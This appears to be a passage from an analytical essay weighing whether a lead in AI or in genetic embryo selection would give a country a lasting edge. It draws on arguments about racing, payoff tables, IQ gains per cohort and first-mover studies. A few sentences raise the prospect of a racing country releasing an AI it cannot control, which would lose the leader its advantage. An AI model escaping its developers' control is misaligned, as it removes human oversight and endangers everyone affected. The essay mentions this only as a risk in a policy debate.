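Ding and Dafoe's second implication partly contradicts the idea that leads fade. Other political scientists, including Daniel Drezner and Michael Horowitz, had suggested that technologies driven by private business spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armies. Ding and Dafoe reply that laggards "do not inevitably catch up", because buying a dynamo or a radio is a small part of learning to use electricity. An army backed by a strong AI industry could therefore stay ahead for decades, though in their account it could not turn a new model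 into world domination within a year.

### How big a lead would domination take?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that very advanced AI might let its owner dominate rivals who have only today's AI. They doubt that it would do the same against rivals who are slightly behind.

AI progress can be pictured as a series of numbered capability levels. Perhaps no single step is decisive, and a country at level 30 could dominate only if its rivals were still at level 15. Winning the race by a few months would then bring little advantage. People who want to race seem to assume instead that at some level, AI defeats anything one level below it.

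Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a fifteen-level lead would be very hard to build. If each improvement takes more computing power and data than the last, the leader has to work harder for its next step than a follower does to repeat an earlier one. A follower that fears being left far behind may also resort to copying, theft or sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that none of this is conclusive. Better algorithms might keep producing still better ones, and a large gap could then open quickly.

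They show what this does to the case for racing with a table of payoffs. The numbers below are what one country gets, depending on what its rival does:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as supporters of racing see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after the revisions | 3 | 1 |

In the supporters' version, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race makes catastrophes more likely, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. A country whose rival holds back then gains nothing by racing, so both can safely hold back.

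Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to look only at the order of the numbers, but a small change in the numbers can alter that order. If doubts about domination lowered the 4 only to 3.5, racing would again be the better choice whatever the rival did. Even in the revised version, a country that expects its rival to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both authors take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race. They argue that nobody can be certain of this, and that holding back makes the rival less likely to race.

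### Leads that last for months

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, criticises the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". That belief depends on a *durable lead assumption*, the idea that a burst of speed now will produce a gap that rivals cannot soon close.

Those who expect a lead in AI to last point out that the best models need data centres costing billions of dollars, that the United States can restrict exports of advanced chips, and that customers find it troublesome to switch platforms. Abiri replies that such advantages have not kept rivals away so far. In 2024, private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. Yet in a ranking based on users' preferences, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one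 fell from about 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months.

Abiri gives several reasons to think a lead in AI would fade. Developers openly released about two-thirds of the large general-purpose models of 2023. Researchers often change jobs, and a contract can stop them from handing over documents but not from using what they have learned. Training costs also fall quickly. A model as good as GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, cost $4.6 million to train that year and $450,000 two years later.

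The falling cost is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows how cheaply a follower can reach a level the leader has already passed. A company that matched GPT-3 in 2022 for a tenth of the price was still two years behind. Open release and the movement of researchers are better reasons to expect short leads, since they can give followers the leader's recent ideas. In 2026, Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* described AI models as fast becoming commodities and reported that programmers using the coding tool Cursor had switched to a new favourite model nearly every month of the previous year.

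Abiri accepts that even a short lead could be useful. He writes that giving up safety rules for a year of superiority might be rational if it let a country protect its critical infrastructure or make a breakthrough in defence. But he argues against doing so because a race would make everyone less safe. Rivals would soon copy the dangerous abilities, and a country in a hurry might release an AI that it could not control. These would be reasons to regret winning even if leads lasted for decades.

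Abiri has less to say against Bostrom's claim that the leader's gains compound. He answers that early rules on chemical weapons and biotechnology gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them. But better chemical weapons did not help anyone invent the next ones faster, so these examples are weak evidence about a technology that might speed up its own development.

### If the technology improves itself

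The most serious objection to the whole historical argument is that AI, unlike electricity, could design better versions of itself. If AI takes over AI research, a leader might move ahead faster than its discoveries could spread. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a version of this forecast in which China seems to be ahead in spreading AI through its economy, but the United States is ahead in AI that improves itself, so the gap between the two leading countries will soon widen rapidly. The article presents this as reasonable, but notes that people in China are also working on self-improvement, with a different theory of what intelligence requires.

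In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (May 2026), Ding accepts that self-improvement could make AI different from earlier technologies, but he expects organisations to still adapt slowly. He cites an OpenAI team that built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time its engineers spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and their main job changed from programming to setting up and supervising AI agents. Ding argues that if three engineers at a leading AI company had to make such adjustments, a whole economy or army will need far longer.

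That is a good reason to expect slow effects on national income. It is weaker evidence about the gap between AI developers, because an intelligence explosion would need only a few laboratories to reorganise themselves. The OpenAI team apparently did reorganise, since the Friday clean-ups did not last. One reader who admired Ding's book told him that dismissing rapid self-improvement "seems like an analytical mistake".

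Among the other sceptics, Alexander argues that compute limits self-improvement, which would give rivals time to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like Hendrycks and colleagues, argue instead that the leader might lose control of its AI. The leader would then lose its advantage even if no rival had caught up.

### If models are equal but their use is not

A second objection, which applies even if AI never improves itself, is that two countries with equally good models may have very different amounts of hardware to run them on. Abiri cites a figure that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China to show that more hardware has not produced a lasting lead in models. But the same hardware also runs the models, and a country with the same model and ten times the computing power could run ten times as many copies.

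Alexander himself later emphasised hardware when he returned to the subject in November 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises his reasoning. Safety rules would add at most 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training, which is small compared with a tenfold advantage in compute, while decisions about chip exports could put that advantage anywhere from 1.7-fold to 30-fold. This argument against fearing safety rules assumes that the leader has a large advantage in hardware.

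Sytsma describes two ways such an advantage could grow without an intelligence explosion. A country that uses AI more widely gets more experience and data to improve it with. It also earns more, and can spend the extra income on more data centres. Either could widen a lead that began when countries' models were nearly equal.

Ding agrees that countries with equally good models would not necessarily use them equally. He notes that China has large cloud computing companies such as Alibaba, yet Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. He therefore expects the United States to put AI to work more effectively, contrary to the view that China is ahead in spreading its use. The cloud figure measures an older technology, so it can't settle which country will do better with AI.

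A sceptic can say that the advantage that comes from using AI well is also open to countries that did not invent it. They can still train engineers and help small firms adopt the technology, and they may have fewer old institutions in the way. The resulting gaps between countries may also be modest. Japan did not overtake the United States, but at 90 percent of American productivity it was still rich, and no other country had come to dominate it.

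This answer depends on people continuing to fit the technology to each business, as they did with electricity and computers. If AI can do that work, a country with few engineers but enough hardware could adopt AI quickly. A country short of hardware could then no longer catch up by expanding its universities.

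## The case that genetic enhancement would give a lasting edge

The main reason some people expect a lead from genetic enhancement to last is that a country cannot buy a generation of more able citizens, whereas one with too few computer chips can buy more within a year or two, if someone will sell them.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Bostrom note that human capital, the abilities and skills that make people productive, strongly affects the income of individuals and countries, and that science depends on it. They expect embryo selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. Large effects could build up over several generations, or come sooner if scientists learn to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells.

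In his book of the same year, Bostrom sketched how the effects would depend on how many parents took part. He assumed that researchers knew the effects of all the common genetic variants that influence intelligence, which they still do not.

| Share of children selected | Best of 10 embryos | Best of 100 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.25% | Negligible for a generation | A noticeable minority in the most selective jobs |
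| 10% | A large share of Harvard's undergraduates; the next generation dominates the most demanding professions | Selected people dominate science, law, medicine and engineering within a generation |
| Over 90% | Substantial growth in education and income | IQs typical of eminent scientists become more than ten times as common |

Bostrom expected some countries to ban selection on moral or religious grounds. Germany avoids anything resembling enhancement because of its history of eugenics. China or Singapore, which have long-term population policies, might promote selection. Once the results began to show, the countries that had refused would have strong reasons to follow, for fear of falling behind in science, trade and war.

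He thought attitudes might change in as little as a decade, as they had with IVF. A few years before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, only 18 percent of Americans said they would use the procedure to treat infertility. Shortly after the birth, 53 percent said they would. If other countries changed their minds that quickly, the leader would have a head start of perhaps ten or twenty years. Those who argue for a lasting edge try to explain why rivals could not make up those years.

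### Gains that children inherit

Teachers have to educate each generation from the beginning, but parents pass on their genetic variants without further effort. If selection raised a country's average IQ by 5 points and then stopped, later generations would on average keep the genetic gain. IQ tests have an average score of 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

A single family would keep less of the advantage. Each parent passes on half of their DNA, so if a person with a 10-point genetic gain has children with someone who lacks it, the children will inherit 5 points on average. The grandchildren will inherit an average of 2.5 if the children also marry outside the selected group.

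Selecting again in every generation would add to the gain. Bostrom calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos for ten generations in a row would achieve far more than choosing the best of a hundred once. Ten generations would normally take two or three centuries. Iterated embryo selection, which breeds successive generations in the laboratory, might produce them in a few years. The procedure would be expensive, but scientists would need to do it only once, because the resulting cells could supply very large numbers of embryos.

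Accumulating gains can preserve a lead without widening it. Suppose two countries each gain 5 points per generation and one starts a generation earlier. The leader stays 5 points ahead as long as both continue, so λ in the gap equation is zero. That lead would amount to dominance only if 5 points were decisive and the follower had to repeat every step. With iterated selection, a follower that bought or stole the leader's cells could start from the leader's latest generation.

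The gap could widen if genetically selected people improved the methods of selection faster than anyone else. In *SRG 4*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one reader imagined an "ultraintelligent person" who could produce even better people and set off an intelligence explosion. Another replied that nobody, however clever, would have time to become an expert in every field. Each round of improvement would also have to wait until the children from the last round grew up, unless unselected scientists could do the work in the meantime.

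### More people at the top

A small rise in the average can greatly increase the number of people with exceptional scores. If IQ follows a bell curve with an average of 100, about 0.13 percent of people score above 145. If the average rises to 105 and the spread stays the same, 0.38 percent do, nearly three times as many. The number above 130 only doubles. If a few exceptional people make most of the important discoveries, a modest change in the average could have a large effect on science.

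The calculation assumes that every child receives the 5-point gain. If only a tenth did, the number scoring above 145 would rise by less than a fifth.

Population size also matters. A country of 300 million with an average IQ of 105 would have about 1.1 million people above 145, while a country of 1.4 billion with an average of 100 would have 1.9 million. Willy and Faria (2025), in *Techno-natalism*, point out that small states such as Athens in the fifth century BC and England in the eighteenth century had great influence for a time, but that larger rivals eventually adopt and refine what the pioneers invent. They think Singapore could become a great power only with military technology too advanced for larger countries to copy, which they consider unlikely.

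A lasting lead from this source would therefore need a large country or a gain much bigger than 5 points. The country would also have to keep its discoveries to itself, because if it published them, everyone would benefit from its extra scientists.

### Able people and their neighbours

Some of the benefits might be harder to export. The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly and the economist Garett Jones, whom Willy and Faria cite, argue that intelligence has network effects, so each person does better when the people around them are more intelligent.

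Part of Anomaly and Jones's evidence comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players face the same choice round after round and can punish a betrayal in the next round. In an experiment by Proto and colleagues, students took an IQ test and played the game on a later day. Without telling them, the researchers had paired high scorers with high scorers and low scorers with low scorers. The high-scoring pairs were exceptionally likely to reach full cooperation. Anomaly and Jones found four experiments that compared pairs in this way. All four showed a positive relationship between intelligence and cooperation, which was statistically significant in three. They conclude only that two intelligent people together are better at seeing the benefits of cooperation, not that intelligent people are kinder.

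They expect similar effects across a whole country. People with higher scores tend to save more, and a surprisingly large part of a country's savings stays inside its borders, where neighbours can borrow it. High scorers also tend to know more about government when they vote.

Complex industries may benefit most, because one mistake can ruin the work of thousands of people. The economist Michael Kremer called this an O-ring economy, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a simple version, a product needs *n* steps, a worker gets each one right with probability *q*, and the product works only if every step is right:

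chance of success = qⁿ

With 20 steps and *q* = 0.95, the product works 36 percent of the time. If *q* rises to 0.97, it works 54 percent of the time. Making each worker 2 percent more reliable therefore raises output by half.

Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence than the experiments. Anomaly and Jones cite studies in which countries with higher average test scores have better economic institutions and more complex industries. But rich, well-governed countries can also afford the schools and nutrition that raise test scores, and many of the national averages rest on poor data. The comparisons therefore can't show how much effect a genetic change would have.

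For the edge to last, network effects would also have to keep growing as ability rose. Anomaly and Jones accept that the benefits may stop at some threshold, in which case a follower could reach the same level and close the gap. They aim to give parents a moral reason to choose enhancement, and they do not predict that one country will dominate the others.

### Years that a late country cannot buy back

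Suppose two countries adopt the same method ten years apart, and in each country every child born after adoption is selected. People work from age 20 to 60. The leader's first selected workers start in year 20 and the follower's in year 30. From year 30 to year 60, the selected share of the workforce is 25 percentage points higher in the leading country, and the gap does not close until year 70.

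A ten-year delay in policy would thus give the leader an advantage for half a century, whatever the follower did for its children after year 10. This is the best argument that a genetic lead would last, because it doesn't depend on secrecy or an intelligence explosion. But the advantage might be small. If selection added 10 points per person, the leader's workforce would average only 2.5 points more than the follower's for most of that time.

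The follower could also hire the leader's adults. Willy and Faria note that countries already compete for highly skilled workers and that the losers suffer a brain drain. A leader would need to keep its selected citizens at home, or at least attract as many able people as it lost. Their abilities would also need to stay scarce for decades, and they would not if AI could do the same work. If methods improved during the delay, the follower's children might even be more able than the leader's. Sparrow (2015) warns in *Enhancement and Obsolescence* that each enhanced cohort could lose out to the next.

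### Pressure on countries that refuse

A lead would last longest if rivals refused the technology altogether. In *The designer baby debate could start a war*, an excerpt from his book *Hacking Darwin*, the futurist Jamie Metzl asks what the leader of a country that refused it could do.

A country could ban enhancement, accept the consequences, and hope that enhancement turns out to be harmful. But the ban would be hard to enforce. Border officials would have to test visitors and pregnant women returning from abroad, and they usually couldn't tell whether someone's genes had been changed without a record of the original genome. Metzl thinks an effective ban would require a police state.

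The leader might instead give in as talented people left to get the services elsewhere, parents heard that foreign children were doing better on IQ tests, and generals worried about enhanced enemy soldiers. In Metzl's story, the government calls a referendum and the leader votes to join in.

The remaining option is to stop everyone else. The country could try persuasion, then a treaty, then sanctions, and finally military force. Metzl doubts that a treaty would work, given how hard it has been to get an enforceable one on climate change. He asks whether the United States and China might fight if China enhanced its population and the United States refused to.

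Metzl thinks competition will very probably push humanity towards genetic engineering, though unevenly. If he is right, most countries that refuse will eventually adopt it, and few leading countries will be alone for long. His scenarios support a lasting edge only if other countries keep refusing for decades and nobody attacks the leader in the meantime.

### China, Israel and national power

In *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming* (The New Atlantis, 2025), Bill Drexel expects AI to make genetic data much easier to interpret, so that parents could choose more accurately among the many embryos that laboratory-made eggs would provide. He argues China has the data and the will to go first. The Chinese genomics company BGI has run a project to find the genetic basis of IQ, and the Communist Party's 2021 five-year plan included a goal to "improve the quality of the birth population."

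Drexel worries that China might gain a first-mover advantage "in shaping the norms" for the new technology. A country could set those norms without having the most able citizens. His evidence that China would go first is also mixed. China imprisoned He Jiankui, the scientist behind the first gene-edited babies, although a party newspaper had at first praised the experiment. In the United States, by contrast, parents can legally select embryos for psychological traits.

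Low IVF use also makes China less likely to lead in adopting genetic enhancement. Willy and Faria report that in 2018 there were 759 IVF cycles per million people in China, 922 in the United States and 5,711 in Israel. Few of these cycles involved selection for intelligence, but a country that already uses IVF widely could add such selection more easily. Israel might therefore lead in adoption, but it is so small that larger countries could overtake it later.

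Willy and Faria make the broadest claim about national power. They think countries that successfully adopt "techno-natalism", meaning policies that promote reproductive technology to achieve population goals, will probably gain a geopolitical advantage. Intelligence is only part of their case. They also argue that more births would slow the workforce's decline, and that healthier children would cost less to care for and produce more as adults. These benefits would be especially valuable where birth rates are very low, as in China, Japan and South Korea.

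They also describe what could cancel the advantage. Even when doctors transfer a single embryo, major birth defects are 18 percent more common among children conceived with assisted reproduction, though the parents' own fertility problems may explain some of this. Parents might select traits, such as extreme competitiveness, that help their own child but harm the group. Quarrels over the technology could divide a country.

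Willy and Faria accept that the effect on national power is negligible in most countries today. IVF accounts for only 1 to 3 percent of births in most Western countries, so even a very effective way of choosing embryos would barely change the national average. They also expect other countries to copy any success, because leaders who see another country benefiting will fear falling behind. A lasting national lead would require very wide use at home and very little abroad, even though everyone could see the results.

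### An advantage for a class of families

Families could gain an edge much sooner than countries, since even a few thousand selected children could take a noticeable share of places at elite universities. Their parents would benefit even if the country did not, because much of the gain would come from beating other applicants.

Live Science (2026) warns that unselected children could also face discrimination, lower expectations and the stigma of seeming genetically inferior. Selected children might then do better partly because teachers and employers expected them to, even if the genetic difference was small.

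Willy and Faria think genetic enhancement could in the long term divide countries into enhanced and unenhanced castes. For the foreseeable future, they expect enhanced people to stay within the natural range of human ability. The gain halves each time a selected person has children with an unselected one, so members of a lasting caste would have to marry one another or keep selecting. Other families would also have to remain unable to afford the same service, which governments could prevent by paying for the service. In the United States, a cycle of IVF costs roughly $16,000, about as much as a year of public schooling for one child.

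## The case that a genetic lead would be overtaken

The first country to use genetic enhancement would be using its earliest and probably weakest form. A person who grew from a selected or edited embryo keeps the same genes for life, however much the methods improve afterwards. The philosopher Robert Sparrow based an argument against enhancement on this fact, which also gives later adopters some hope of catching up.

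### Why each cohort might outdo the last

In 2015, Sparrow asked what would happen if enhancement improved about as fast as consumer electronics, so that the best method looked dated within five years and hopeless within ten. People's abilities now stay near their peak, relative to everyone else's, for perhaps 20 or 30 years. With such rapid progress, that period would shrink to two or three years in their early twenties, after which younger people would outdo them for the rest of their lives.

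Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's Child*, applied the argument to gene editing. Children conceived in 2035 would have much better edits than those conceived in 2030, and children conceived in 2040 would have better ones still. A child's edits might be out of date at birth, because clinics would already be offering better ones for new embryos. Employers would compete for each new birth cohort, then lose interest a few years later when a better one came along. Edited people could not update their genes the way programmers can retrain when their skills go out of date.

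Sparrow doubts that progress will be this fast, but he assumes it for the sake of argument because advocates of enhancement need it. Scientists know so little about the genetics of traits like intelligence that only rapid progress could make enhancement practical in the next couple of decades. He concedes that slow progress would remove most of the problem, because people might then have thirty or forty good years before younger rivals surpassed them, much as they do now.

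His argument is about individuals, so applying it to countries is an inference. A country that adopts enhancement ten years late starts with a method that has had ten more years of development, so its first enhanced children will be more able than the leader's first. The leader can't go back and improve its older children, so progress makes them obsolete. But the country itself does not become obsolete, because it can use the new method for its next children, who will then be as able as the follower's.

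A method might add 1 IQ point to every child born in its first year, 2 in its second, and so on up to 10 in its tenth, after which it stops improving. A follower that starts five years late with the improved method adds 6 points to its first children. The leader's head start is then only five cohorts, which gained 1 to 5 points. If people work from age 20 until they turn 65, then by the time the leader's whole workforce is enhanced, its average has risen by 9.0 points and the follower's by 8.7, which leaves the leader ahead by a third of a point.

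To overtake, the follower would need the leader to keep using an old method, perhaps because its regulators were slow to approve the new one, or to make a mistake that the follower noticed in time to avoid, such as choosing variants that turned out to cause illness.

Rapid progress could also discourage people in the leading country from using the method. Sparrow points out that the longer parents wait, the better the enhancement their child will get, so they always have a reason to wait. If many parents did so, the early cohorts would contain few enhanced children. He suggests that people might even prefer a ban, since each family has a reason to join a race that leaves nearly everyone worse off. He also thinks that people with different generations of enhancement might benefit less from one another's abilities, which would weaken the network effects that Anomaly and Jones expect to help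 an enhanced country.

### Would methods improve that quickly?

Schaefer (2019), in *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement*, thinks slow progress is much more likely. A large rise in intelligence would require editing many genetic variants at once, which would almost certainly affect other traits too. Nobody would know whether the edits had worked until the child grew up, so it would take decades to learn whether a newer method was better than an older one. In our lifetimes, he expects small changes to single genes, each accounting for a tiny part of the variation in IQ.

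If he is right, a follower gains little by waiting for a better method, but small improvements also give the leader only a small lead in ability. Because results are slow to appear, a follower that waits to learn from the leader's mistakes gives the leader twenty or more extra cohorts. Copying the leader immediately would avoid that delay but would mean taking the same risks.

Having to wait for children to grow up slows progress in embryo selection less than in editing. Researchers can test a new polygenic score on living adults by comparing its predictions with their intelligence test results, so scores could improve a good deal within one generation, even if editing did not.

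Schaefer also expects the differences between cohorts to be too small for people to rank one another by them. Even a fairly large improvement would leave a lot of overlap between cohorts. If a new method added 5 points more than the old one, a random person from the newer cohort would outscore a random person from the older one only about 59 percent of the time.

Trade-offs would make ranking even harder. He Jiankui edited a gene to protect babies from HIV, but the altered gene may make people more vulnerable to West Nile virus. Schaefer uses this example to argue against the fear that society will judge everyone on a single scale of genetic quality. The argument is weaker for competition between countries, because a government that wants more scientists may care about one trait and accept the side effects.

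In *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, the philosopher Julian Savulescu argues that even if enhancements improve quickly, that is no reason to refuse them. If parents could edit an embryo so that their child lived to 160 instead of 80, and ten years later other parents could give their children 320 years, the first child would still have gained 80 years. He thinks it would be wrong to deny people that benefit just to keep everyone equal.

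He thinks shame and regret are avoidable, since people can learn not to envy others and governments can distribute enhancements fairly. He also argues that someone conceived now cannot complain that their parents should have waited ten years, because the parents would then have had a different child from a different egg and sperm. The complaint would make sense only if the parents could have frozen the same embryo and edited it later, so he suggests a law against freezing embryos for long periods.

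Most of this answers only the ethical argument. If the follower has a better method and the leader doesn't adopt it, the follower will pull ahead whether or not anyone feels envious. But Savulescu's point about the first child matters to a government deciding when to start. Longer and healthier lives are worth having even if a rival's citizens live longer still, so a country might adopt enhancement early without expecting to stay ahead.

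Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, considers AI and robots a much more immediate threat to people's usefulness than genetic enhancement, so a genetic lead might lose its value before any rival matched it.

### How rivals would get the method

A follower would not have to repeat the leader's research. Scientists commonly publish the estimates that go into polygenic scores, and any laboratory that can read an embryo's DNA can use them to calculate its score. Collecting the data, the hardest part of the work, would already be done.

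Copying would not always be this easy. Companies own some of the data behind the largest studies and restrict its use. Scores also predict less well in populations whose ancestry differs from that of the people studied, most of whom have so far had European ancestors. A country such as China could copy the statistical methods but would need to study its own population to get the full benefit.

Parents could go abroad instead of waiting for their own country to catch up. Clinics can earn money from foreign patients as well as local ones, and people already travel for treatments they can't get at home. Germany, for example, has long banned egg donation, so German women who need donated eggs have gone to countries such as Spain and the Czech Republic.

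Sparrow rejects the common claim that governments cannot control such technologies. Governments pay for much of the research and license the doctors who would provide the treatment. But a licence binds only doctors who work in the country that issued it.

Some patients who went abroad would get poor treatment. In an Upworthy Science interview, the science writer Carl Zimmer says that many people already travel to countries that do not check what clinics promise. He describes stem cell clinics that make ridiculous claims, do not produce the promised results, and sometimes harm their patients. Parents who bought embryo selection from such a clinic would find it especially hard to tell whether it had worked, because they would never know how their other embryos would have turned out.

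Travel alone would do little to close a gap between countries. If the parents of 1 percent of a country's children went abroad for selection and each child gained 5 points, the average for that cohort would rise by 0.05 points. Travel might matter more politically, because a government would find it harder to defend a ban that rich families could easily avoid.

The history of IVF suggests that a method can be available in many countries long before they use it at similar rates. Chinese doctors knew how to do IVF by 2018, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why Israel still used it so much more. Money, public funding and attitudes to family size probably explain more of the difference. A lead in the use of genetic enhancement could therefore outlast a lead in the technology by decades.

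A follower could also overtake the leader by selecting a larger share of its children. Suppose the leader selects 10 percent of its children and a rival that starts five years later selects 50 percent, with a gain of 5 points for each selected child. The average gain per cohort is 0.5 points in the leading country and 2.5 in the rival. After the rival's first two years of selection, the average gains of its two cohorts add up to 5 points, while those of the leader's seven add up to 3.5. The rival's workforce would overtake the leader's when these children grew up, about 27 years after the leader began.

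### What a head start is worth

Now suppose both countries select every child, each child gains 5 points, and the follower starts five years late. People again work from 20 until they turn 65, so the workforce contains 45 cohorts of roughly equal size. At most five of them differ between the two countries:

largest gap = 5 points × 5/45 ≈ 0.6 points

No gap appears for the first twenty years. It then opens over five years, as the leader's extra cohorts start work, and stays at about 0.6 points for the next forty. It closes between years 65 and 70, when those cohorts retire. As in the earlier example of a ten-year delay, the follower can't make the gap close sooner, but it might not notice a difference of 0.6 points. Schooling or migration could easily create a larger difference between two groups of workers.

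This calculation assumes that every selected child ends up 5 points above the old average, whatever genes the parents had. That might be true if everyone used the same method and it had a fixed limit. The result changes if gains build up over generations. If parents are always 30 years old, the leader's first selected children begin having children in year 30. Those children inherit 5 points and gain another 5 from selection. The follower's babies do not reach 10 points until year 35. The leader's babies are one step ahead for five years in every thirty, so the gap never closes permanently. It averages 5 × 5/30, or about 0.8 points.

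The table shows the same calculation for longer head starts, with years counted from when the leader began.

| Head start | Largest gap if gains do not build up | Year this gap closes | Average long-term gap if gains build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.6 points | 70 | 0.8 points |
| 15 years | 1.7 points | 80 | 2.5 points |
| 30 years | 3.3 points | 95 | 5 points |
| 45 years | 5 points | 110 | 7.5 points |
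| 60 years | 5 points | 125 | 10 points |

If gains do not build up from one generation to the next, the gap can't exceed 5 points, and a head start of more than 45 years only makes the gap last longer. If they do build up, a country that starts two generations late stays 10 points behind for as long as both countries continue at the same pace. That lead in ability would meet the definition of a lasting advantage.

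Better methods would reduce even this lead. Suppose selection adds 2 points in the first generation and, as methods improve, 8 in the second, and the follower starts one generation (30 years) late. The leader's newborns will then have gained 10 points in total and the follower's 8, so the leader will be only 2 points ahead. If scientists later found a way to bring any embryo up to the same high level in one step, the follower could close the gap among newborns immediately, though its older workers would still be behind.

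A rich country that wanted the technology would probably not wait 30 years. Delays that long are more likely in countries that can't pay for it or refuse it for moral or religious reasons. In *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, Buchanan, Cole and Keohane (2015) warn that when a powerful innovation reaches only some people, those who have it may be able to dominate or exclude the rest. Buchanan has also applied this concern to human enhancement. His book *Beyond Humanity* has a chapter on distributive justice and access to innovation, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

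Buchanan and colleagues propose a new international institution to reduce the problem, rather than relying on markets to solve it. Based on the figures in the table, cutting a poor country's delay from 45 years to 15 would reduce its largest gap from 5 points to 1.7. If gains build up, it would reduce the long-term gap from 7.5 points to 2.5. The country would still need enough clinics, and parents willing to use them.

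## How long earlier technological leads lasted

Alexander and Ding expect a lead in AI to fade because earlier leads faded, while Kokotajlo drew the opposite conclusion from nineteenth-century warships. Past leads are a good guide only if AI and genetic enhancement share the features that made those leads long or short.

### Firms that sold a product first

Until the early 1990s, most research suggested that pioneering firms did well for a long time. Much of it used PIMS, a database of figures that companies reported about their own businesses. The pioneers in PIMS held about 29 percent of their markets on average, and almost half of them were market leaders. But PIMS covered only surviving businesses, as Golder and Tellis pointed out in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993). It also let companies classify themselves, and 52 percent of them claimed to be pioneers.

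Leaving out failed firms produces survivor bias. Suppose ten firms each create a market, five go out of business, and the other five each end up with 20 percent of their own market. The average share is 10 percent, but a researcher who can find only the survivors will report 20 percent.

Golder and Tellis found that pioneers in 36 product categories had an average market share of 10 percent. Counting only the pioneers that survived raises the average to 19 percent, so survivor bias explains nearly half of the gap between 10 percent and the roughly 30 percent found in earlier studies. Golder and Tellis thought the rest probably came from mistakes about who had been first.

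Old periodicals show how easily people forget early leaders. In the 1960s, for example, the magazine Financial World called Howard Johnson's the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains." A modern reader would guess that the description referred to McDonald's.

Only four of the 36 pioneers still led their markets, although Golder and Tellis had chosen many of the categories in a way that favoured pioneers. They included seven categories because each had a famous pioneer, such as Polaroid. The failure rate was 67 percent for durable goods and 28 percent for other goods. Golder and Tellis attributed the difference to faster technological change in durable goods.

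Some firms kept a lead for decades, but few of them had been first. The trade magazine Advertising Age listed 25 brands that led their markets in 1923, and 19 of them still led in 1983. Gillette was one of the 19, but it started selling safety razors 27 years after the first company did. In the 36 categories that Golder and Tellis studied, the firms that led during the market's early growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, and 53 percent of them still led at the time of the study. Golder and Tellis credit these firms' success to their willingness to spend heavily on building the market.

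The study measured market share, so a pioneer it counted as a failure may have made a good profit before closing. In a 2012 handbook chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, Lieberman and Montgomery cite research by William Boulding and Markus Christen, which found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Twelve years of higher profits may easily justify going first, but they are not a lasting advantage.

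### How the pace of change matters

In 2005 the management scholars Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla tried to explain why only some studies found an advantage for pioneers. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they concluded that pioneers were more likely to stay ahead when the market developed slowly and the technology did not change much. A pioneer in a slow market has time to win most of the customers before rivals arrive, while in a fast one rivals can sign up new customers as they appear, without taking any from the pioneer. A big change in technology can also make the pioneer's experience and equipment useless.

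Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas (2016), in *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages*, studied 65 mobile phone companies in 19 European markets between 1998 and 2008, as the industry moved to third-generation networks. In 1999, the pioneers' average operating profit margin was 33 percentage points higher than the followers'. By 2008, the difference had fallen to 11 points.

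Some of this narrowing would probably have happened anyway, as the followers grew out of their early losses. Gomez and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of the new technology separately, allowing for the number of competitors and for each company's results in the previous year. It cut the pioneers' edge in profit margin from 4.4 to 1.6 points a year. Their model also carries about 72 percent of one year's margin into the next, so a yearly edge builds up over time:

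long-term edge = yearly edge / (1 − 0.72)

This gives about 16 points with the old technology and 6 with the new one. The pioneers' edge in market share barely changed, falling from 1.39 to 1.27 points a year. Rapid market growth also reduced their edge in market share but had no clear effect on their edge in profit. The study covers only one industry, and even there the pioneers kept part of their advantage.

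*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* compares 36 product categories and reports that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often in the categories where later entrants gained most from newer technology.

Rivals can copy an innovation quickly even when a patent protects it. Lieberman and Montgomery describe 1981 research by the economist Edwin Mansfield in which rivals duplicated 60 percent of patented innovations within four years, at about 65 percent of the pioneer's cost.

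### How technologies spread between countries

Countries have usually taken longer than firms to catch up. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over the last two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Comin and Hobijn estimate that differences in adoption explain at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

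Records rarely give the year in which a country adopted a technology, so researchers in this field infer it from how use grew afterwards. A simple version of their equation is:

log of use = a + bt + c × ln(t − v − D)

Here *t* is the current year, *v* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag, so *t* − *v* − *D* is the number of years since adoption. The logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens, so if use in a country is still rising steeply, the technology probably arrived recently. The term *a* measures how heavily the country uses the technology, *b* is a steady trend, and *c* sets how strongly use responds to the time since adoption.

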